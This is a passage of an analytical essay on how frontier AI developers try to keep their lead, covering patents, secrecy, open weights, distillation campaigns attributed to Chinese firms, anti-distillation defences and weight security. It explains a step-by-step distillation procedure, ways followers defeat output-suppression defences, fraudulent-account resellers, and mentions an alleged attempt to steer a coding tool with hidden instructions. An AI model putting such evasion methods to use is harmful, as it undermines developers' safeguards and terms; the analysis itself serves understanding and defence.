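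An inventor can also protect an idea with a patent, which makes the idea public but gives its owner the exclusive right to use it for up to 20 years. Most firms rely on patents less than one might expect. Wesley Cohen, John Walsh and Richard Nelson, the economist behind the catching-up equation, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories of American manufacturers in 1994 and published the results as *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They asked each laboratory what share of its innovations each method had protected effectively.

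| Method of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time (being first) | 53% | 38% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Firms that chose not to patent an invention often said the application would reveal too much, or that rivals could legally invent around the patent. Secrecy protected processes as well as it protected products, but patents were much less effective for processes than for products. A process stays inside the factory, where rivals can't inspect it, so its owner gains less from a patent and would struggle to prove that somebody had copied it.

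A method for training a model is a process in this sense. OpenAI would have trouble showing that a competitor had used its method, since the competitor's training code is secret too. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, by which time the best followers would have caught up two or three times over. A US patent also has no force in China, so a Chinese developer could read it and use the method there. Patents therefore do little to protect a lead in AI, though a company may still want some to defend itself in lawsuits. The survey covers manufacturers in the early 1990s, but their reasons for distrusting patents apply even more strongly to AI.

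### What secrecy costs the leader

A leading developer that forbids publishing may find it harder to recruit. Bostrom expects this to deter the best young researchers most, since they have the most to gain from showing what they can do.

DeepMind may fit this pattern, but current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons why people left. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about 2, according to figures from the data company Zeki that Nolan reports. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Staff instead cited higher pay elsewhere, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some of those who left had also joined to do open-ended science and did not want to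 build products.

Where departing researchers go is evidence that secrecy isn't the main reason they leave. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and another 14% to OpenAI, neither of which reveals how it trains its best models. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left. Researchers will apparently accept secrecy if the pay and the work are good enough. Becoming secretive may also hurt a company less now than it would have in 2016, because its main competitors have become secretive too.

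A secretive leader also misses out on ideas from outside. When Google published the transformer, researchers everywhere improved it, and Google could use the improvements. Bostrom adds that publishing lets managers compare their research with outside standards. A leader can avoid much of this loss as long as rivals have their own reasons to keep publishing. OpenAI, for example, can read DeepSeek's papers without showing DeepSeek its internal ones.

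The third drawback is duplicated work. If two secretive companies each search the same ten methods for the one that works, they will make 11 attempts in total on average, compared with 5.5 if they shared their results. A leader far ahead of its rivals may not mind, because secrecy is meant to waste their time. But OpenAI and Anthropic are level, so each is probably paying for experiments that have already failed at the other.

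### Kantrowitz's case for openness

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness*, a 1989 Foresight Institute essay, that an open society would in the long run develop better technology than a secretive rival and would therefore be safer. He was writing about military technology in the Cold War.

He argues that in open research, someone who thinks a project is on the wrong track can bring in outside experts. In a secret project, only insiders can judge, so the dispute tends to go to whoever has more influence, and managers avoid changes of direction that would embarrass them. A project that makes small improvements to existing technology can tolerate this, but an ambitious one will make several false starts, and its managers have to be able to admit them.

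Secrecy also hides waste. Managers who do not have to justify their decisions to outsiders can tolerate delays, protect their friends and build up their budgets. Kantrowitz thought this damage accumulates, because an organisation carries its bad habits from one secret project into the next, and the people responsible for correcting those habits benefit from them.

He accepted that secrecy can work for a short time. When an emergency forces an open society to keep secrets, its scientists bring their habits of open criticism, and the urgency keeps them honest. On this view, the Manhattan Project succeeded because it relied on habits formed in an open scientific culture, which its secrecy would eventually have ruined.

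Private companies routinely develop products in secret, and many do it very well, which is a problem for Kantrowitz's argument. Defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, have also done secret work for decades without getting obviously worse, and secret cryptography has had some real successes. Kantrowitz gave few examples and little evidence. The dispute depends on whether the harm from secrecy grows over time or stays about the same. If it stays the same, a leader can weigh it against the benefit and keep its secrets for as long as the benefit is greater, but if it grows, it will eventually outweigh the benefit, and the organisation may notice this later than everyone else.

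The record of secretive organisations can't settle this, because nobody knows how they would have done in the open. But Kantrowitz's reasoning suggests that the risk is greatest for a state project, or a company that keeps its best model to itself, because it gets much less outside feedback than a company that sells its models. The seller gets constant feedback from customers and benchmark results, so it will soon find out if its research has gone wrong. The risk is also greater for safety work than for work on capabilities, since outsiders can more easily see whether a model is clever than whether it is safe.

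A developer can share a discovery with only the people most likely to use it well, such as trusted researchers or a government institute. This gives the developer some of the outside criticism that Kantrowitz wanted, though each extra person who knows the secret might leak it.

### Giving models away

Some companies release their weights because they expect to make more money or gain more influence that way. A firm can profit from a free product if it owns something that becomes more valuable as more people use the product. Bostrom compares this to a mining company that finds a better way to extract ore and earns more from its own deposits even if competitors copy the technique.

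Zuckerberg made this case for Meta in a July 2024 open letter. He wrote that giving Llama away would not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta earned its money from advertising and did not sell access to models. He also argued that if outside programmers adopted Llama, they would improve it and build tools for it, and Meta would avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A company such as Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models, could not make the same argument about revenue.

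Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that any barrier built on closed source was temporary and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He saw his team and its accumulated know-how as DeepSeek's real advantage, and thought publishing helped attract talented people.

Open release can also hurt the leader. Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can offer the model to customers, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. A follower with few paying customers loses little by releasing its weights, while the leader may have to lower its prices. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the top model, at 60% of the price.

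Mozilla also measured the open models' lag by the length of task a model can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so open models are about 4.4 months behind. Customers whose tasks are short enough for either kind have little reason to pay more for a closed model.

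The argument for openness weakens as a company gets closer to the lead. A follower that releases its model weights gives rivals few abilities they don't already have, but a leader that does so gives away its whole lead in finished models, though not the know-how to build the next one. Google keeps its best Gemini models closed and gives away a smaller family called Gemma, which had been downloaded more than 900 million times by the time Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly released two open-weight models weaker than its best closed ones. Releasing weaker models can help a leader win over programmers without showing competitors its most advanced work.

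## Can a leader sell its models without teaching its rivals?

A developer can keep its weights and methods secret and still help its rivals through the models it sells. Any customer can save a model's answers, and a rival that trains on enough of them can skip part of the work of building its own model. American developers have put up defences, but the largest copying campaign Anthropic has reported began two months after the company announced stronger defences. A developer that withholds a model stops rivals from copying it this way, but gives up sales that would help pay for the next one.

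### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the weaker one the student. Developers often distil their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. (Helen Toner leads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.)

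Google researchers published the original method in 2015. Their student learned the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to a language model don't show customers all these probabilities, so a rival has to work with the text alone, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The usual procedure has four steps:

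1. The follower picks a skill, such as programming, and prepares thousands of tasks that require it.
2. It sends the tasks to the stronger model and saves the answers. It asks for the reasoning as well as the result, and for a record of every action if the model works as an agent.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers, one word at a time.

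The training minimises a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the t-th word of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that word given the task and the earlier words. A word assigned a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, while one assigned 90% adds only 0.1. As training lowers the loss, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, including the intermediate steps.

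Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used this method on OpenAI's o1 in November 2024, two months after its preview came out. They chose about 5,000 of its answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the case while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne carried the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

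A stronger model can also grade the student model's answers or invent tasks for it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### What a follower gains

Training on a stronger model's outputs can greatly improve a small model at a narrow skill. *PassNet* (2026) trained a small open model to write programs that speed up the calculations inside neural networks. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 4,476 such tasks, then trained the small model on the 3,899 attempts that scored above a minimum. Its score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, compared with 0.410 for frontier models.

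Most of the value of a model's outputs to a rival is in the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that a student with about 3 billion weights scored 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on a teacher's full reasoning, and 5.2% after training on the final answers alone. This probably overstates the difference, because training on bare answers also teaches a model to answer without working anything out. The effect was smaller in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), where a student that learned to use websites completed 41.5% of test tasks if its examples included the teacher's reasoning, and 33.6% if they didn't.

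Small models distilled from a stronger model lose more of its ability than large ones do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it, using AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Weights in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
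| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student does fairly well on MATH, but it scores less than half as high as the teacher on the other two tests. A follower can therefore seem to have copied a model when it has copied only the easier part.

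Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute that a company short of chips needs several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training method, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on the saving. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation could make up for that difference.

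Followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning, because it trains a model on its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big improvements come from this stage and that copied answers mainly provide a better starting point. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without that starting point, using reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient.

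A teacher can also help during this stage, which weakens the essay's argument. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model practised tasks with a stronger model as its adviser and was then tested alone. It scored 59.8 when it learned from its own attempts in light of the advice, 55.4 when it imitated the answers it had produced with the adviser's help, and 52.1 with no adviser during training. So a follower that only collects answers may miss some of what a stronger model could teach it.

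Distillation also takes time. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But it still had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. A follower that relies on distillation can shorten its lag by switching quickly, but can't remove it.

### The accusations

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had distilled its models for R1, and similar accusations followed. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in just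 over six weeks (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

In an April memo, the White House also accused Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that named six companies. The table combines the agencies' allegations, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, with Anthropic's counts.

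| Company | What the agencies allege | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Took reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool with hidden instructions | Over 13 million |
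| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 | – |
| Z.ai | Took billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | – |

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also wrote that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on data from distillation. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of ordering them.

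Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models.

### The replies

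None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting if it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, a US official told Reuters.

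Distillation is standard practice and is not illegal in itself. Prominent American developers now borrow from Chinese ones too, by building products on their open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But Chinese developers offer those models for anyone to use, while Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

People disagree more about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason.

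The size of the campaigns doesn't settle how useful they were. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, a substantial amount given that his own team used about 20 billion to fine-tune Olmo 3. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but at his assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. A few billion well-chosen tokens might therefore have been useful to DeepSeek, although it spent some of its exchanges on grading and on politically sensitive questions.

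Test results fit the view that distillation copies some abilities much better than others. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on a public software benchmark but scored only about half as much on CAISI's unpublished one. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers target and worse elsewhere. But training on public test problems, without distillation, would produce the same pattern.

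The best test would be to cut off Chinese developers' access to American models and see how far they fell behind. Something like this has begun, but the US government is restricting their access to chips at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects at least 12 months between major releases, rather than the usual six, if it loses all its overseas computing. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing American models and how much from losing chips.

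### Making models harder to copy

Followers want reasoning most, so leading developers hide it or show customers only a summary. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. One experiment suggests that hiding reasoning helps. A student model that learned to use websites from Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 41.5% of tasks, but on only 24.4% when Gemini had a larger thinking budget. The researchers suspect that the larger budget led Gemini to do more of its reasoning out of sight, which left the student less to learn from.

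Hiding the reasoning doesn't stop distillation, though. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that student models still learned something from the summaries that commercial models provide. Followers can also ask a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, which Anthropic caught DeepSeek doing. Hiding the reasoning also keeps honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

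Another defence is to change the model's output so that it stays usable but makes poor training material. Rewriting the model's reasoning in this way cut the GSM8K score of the student model with 3 billion weights from 57.7% to 8.6%. But that student trained on everything it received, and a real follower would pick out the most useful answers.

Allouah and colleagues describe this as a game. Let v measure how much an answer helps the follower's training. The leader's best defence is to multiply the probability of each answer by e^(−λv), where a larger λ means stronger suppression and worse service for customers. The follower's best response is to multiply the weight of each answer in its training by e^(ηv), where a larger η means that it is pickier. Together, the two factors come to

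e^((η−λ)v)

so a follower that is as picky as the leader is suppressive (η = λ) cancels the effect on the mix of answers. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 answers are normally useful, and the leader makes useful answers four times less likely compared with the rest. The follower now gets 200 useful answers and 800 others. It can count each useful answer four times to restore the balance, but to get 500 different ones it has to ask 2,500 questions. The defence has made copying more expensive without preventing it.

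In experiments on mathematics problems, students that chose their examples this way scored about 50% higher against the best existing defences than students that didn't. These defences also use extra compute. The fastest one that Allouah and colleagues tested multiplied the teacher's running time by about 1.6, compared with 2.9 for the best earlier method.

The agencies behind the September advisory recommend a version of this, in which developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

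### Keeping rivals out

OpenAI's terms of use bar customers from training competing models on its outputs, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. The terms give a company grounds to close an account, but they are hard to enforce against a developer in China that signed up under a false name. Lambert points out that people broke such terms for years and smaller model builders faced no consequences. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

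Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A government can add further limits, as the US did with its June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models. Chinese developers get around Anthropic's ban through resellers that send their requests to Claude through thousands of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one took its place.

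Stricter identity checks make it harder to open new accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often used programmes for these groups to set up fake accounts. Real students and start-ups have to go through the same checks. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also block legitimate customers.

Developers can also look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are probably an attempt to copy a skill. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign this way while it was still running.

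A follower can make this harder by using more accounts. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, spread across almost 25,000 accounts, come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could reach. No single account has to look unusual, so the developer must find what connects the accounts. Sharing information between companies helps, because a distiller that one company blocks can move to another or reach the same model through a cloud provider. Anthropic now passes technical details to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and information from other companies helped it identify some of the distillers. Nobody has published figures on how much copying this sharing prevents.

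Anthropic announced these measures in February, and it says the campaign it blames on Alibaba began on 22 April. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says Anthropic added more measures in October, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. The earlier measures may have prevented even more copying, but they clearly still allowed a great deal.

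Washington could increase the penalties for covert distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction firms that engage in it and add them to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. Zhou noted that by mid-October the government had not added any of the Chinese developers to it over distillation.

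### Withholding the model

A developer can make it harder for rivals to distil a model by limiting who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

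Google also cited safety concerns when it first released Gemini 4 Argon only to partners, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The public got access just 13 days later.

The short delays fit the companies' safety explanation. Safeguards against hacking do little to stop a rival from copying a model's ordinary programming skills, so a company worried mainly about distillation would have had reason to wait longer. But the delays don't prove that safety was the motive, because such a company might still have released its model quickly to start selling it.

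Whatever the motive for the delay, followers could not train on Mythos-class answers for about two months, which is useful when the best Chinese models are about six months behind. Google's 13-day delay made little difference. Distillers could still use weaker models in the meantime. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner, even though the campaign had ended four days before Fable 5 came out.

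Some future models may never go on sale. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees are debating whether to keep such models inside the company. The employees worry that nobody can reliably control these models, and some fear that executives will put profit first and release them anyway. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

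A company that keeps a model to itself can still use it for research and make money from it. Mills describes a proposal to offer products for business, science and mathematics while the model stays inside the company. A customer that buys a repaired program or a mathematical proof sees the finished work but can't put millions of its own questions to the model.

A second option is for a developer to keep its strongest model internal and sell a cheaper one distilled from it. Lambert notes that leading developers already use internal models to produce training data for the ones they sell. The developer still has a product to sell, and rivals that distil it learn from the strongest model only indirectly. But a well-distilled model can do much of what the stronger one can, so selling it still exposes much of that capability to rivals. Lambert says that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's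 larger Opus model, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus.

Long delays are expensive. At Parekh's figure of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in almost $7 billion a month. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10%, holding it back for three months would cost about $2 billion, several times the hundreds of millions needed to build a leading system. Lambert expects no leading developer to stop selling access to its models soon.

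Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are also equally good. If Anthropic alone withheld its best model, it would lose revenue as customers moved to OpenAI, and Chinese developers could distill OpenAI's model instead. A leader well ahead of everyone else could wait longer before releasing its best model, because customers and imitators would have no better model to turn to.

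## Can a leader prevent theft and the loss of staff?

A leader can protect its model weights from most criminals, but no leading developer is known to be secure against a determined attack by a major state. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights because employees know them, and a developer in California can't stop its employees from joining a competitor.

Preventing distillation may also make theft more tempting. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned in its report that each legitimate or semi-legitimate route it closes makes stealing the weights more attractive.

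### Weights and secrets compared

The weights of a leading model fill several terabytes. A developer can keep them on a limited number of servers and restrict how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit would not protect a new training method, because a page of text describing it would take about a hundredth of a second to copy, and an employee could also pass it on in conversation.

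Some of the most valuable secrets are also the shortest. The central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. Longer secrets, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, are much harder to take.

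A thief can use stolen weights immediately. Stolen methods can improve every later model, but only if the thief has the chips and engineers to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower whose methods are six months out of date needs about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader for the same result (2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7). If the follower stole all the leader's methods, the compute it needs would fall by about 40%.

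A follower can often test a stolen idea with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to work out about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But some of the most important innovations help mainly in large training runs, so a follower with few chips would gain less from them.

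### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, also at RAND, defined five security levels by the type of attacker each is meant to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
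| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even level 4 is only meant to stop most standard operations by states, and the most capable states can run more than 100 of these a year. If a developer's defences stop 95% of them and each attempt is independent, a state that tries ten times would have a 40% chance of getting the weights. Ten attempts would cost at most $100 million, while building a leading system costs hundreds of millions.

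Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets "Security Level 2+" as the target for models with a risk of serious misuse. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this means level 2 on RAND's scale with added protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states.

In a risk report from February, Anthropic says it protects its weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It doesn't claim to protect them against states with advanced capabilities or "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 includes protection against insiders, so Anthropic's protection seems to fall between levels 2 and 3. In August the company said that no frontier developer, itself included, could meet the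 standard needed to protect against nation-states.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, accepts only approved devices and makes privileged users sign in again every hour. It also limits how much data can leave sensitive systems. But the weights are now in more places. Anthropic offers its models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and it expects new data centres with uneven security to give attackers more openings.

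Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of more capable models recommends RAND's security level 4 for the industry, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. A developer with a lead of a few months can't wait that long, so it has to assume that a determined state might get its current models.

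### What thieves have taken

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, joined the company in 2019 and began taking confidential documents three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he took thousands of pages. Prosecutors said the documents covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including chip designs. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large models, according to Business Today.

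A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret convictions, each of which carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

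Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The August ruling called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that description is accurate, an unsophisticated thief was able to take thousands of pages from Google. But Zhisuan is not among the Chinese developers near the frontier, which fits the view that stolen plans are of limited use without enough chips and engineers.

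Thieves can also learn secrets from everyday discussions between staff. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

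Outsiders may also use a withheld model without stealing it. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a digital key to several of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic says that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out and that nobody accessed the weights. A developer that withholds a model therefore depends on its suppliers' security as well as its own.

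### Competing for staff

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues left the company and started Anthropic in 2021. By late 2026 the two companies were level. Scher estimates that the world has only thousands or tens of thousands of frontier AI researchers, so each departure can matter.

Developers now pay very large sums for a few of these people. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal.

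These sums seem less strange next to the revenue a lead can bring in. If losing one researcher helped a rival take 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion for a year, Anthropic would lose $810 million. Few individuals can be worth that much, but a company may not know in advance which ones are.

Companies also hire whole teams, who already know how to work together. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. A month later Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three former employees from Thinking Machines, a start-up that two of them had helped found. Deals like Google's can be quicker than buying the whole company,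 and the buyer takes on only the staff it wants.

Hiring star researchers has not put Meta in the lead. Eighteen months after its hiring campaign began, the top three developers were still Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta might have been further behind without its new staff, but the case suggests that a rival can't gain a leader's advantage just by hiring individual researchers.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), by Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu, used patents to study whether foreign companies that hired engineers from American companies then built on the former employers' technology. The foreign companies were more likely to do so if they were less tied to their own established technology, and if the engineer's expertise was far from what they already knew. This suggests that a leader loses more when an expert joins a follower that is new to the field than when the same person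 joins a close competitor. But patents are an imperfect guide to AI, because companies rarely patent their most valuable training methods.

### Non-competes and lawsuits

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used agreements lasting up to a year for some staff in the UK and paid them while they waited. The best Chinese models trail by four to eight months, so after a year much of what a researcher knows about current methods would be out of date, though the researcher would still have the skill to invent new ones.

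Notice periods have a similar effect if the employer keeps paying departing staff but stops giving them work. Either way, the leader pays people who aren't working, and the practice annoys staff. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind employees regularly asked him how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there, so they cannot use non-competes for much of their staff. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Many other states therefore still allow them. China also allows them, for up to two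 years, if the employer pays compensation.

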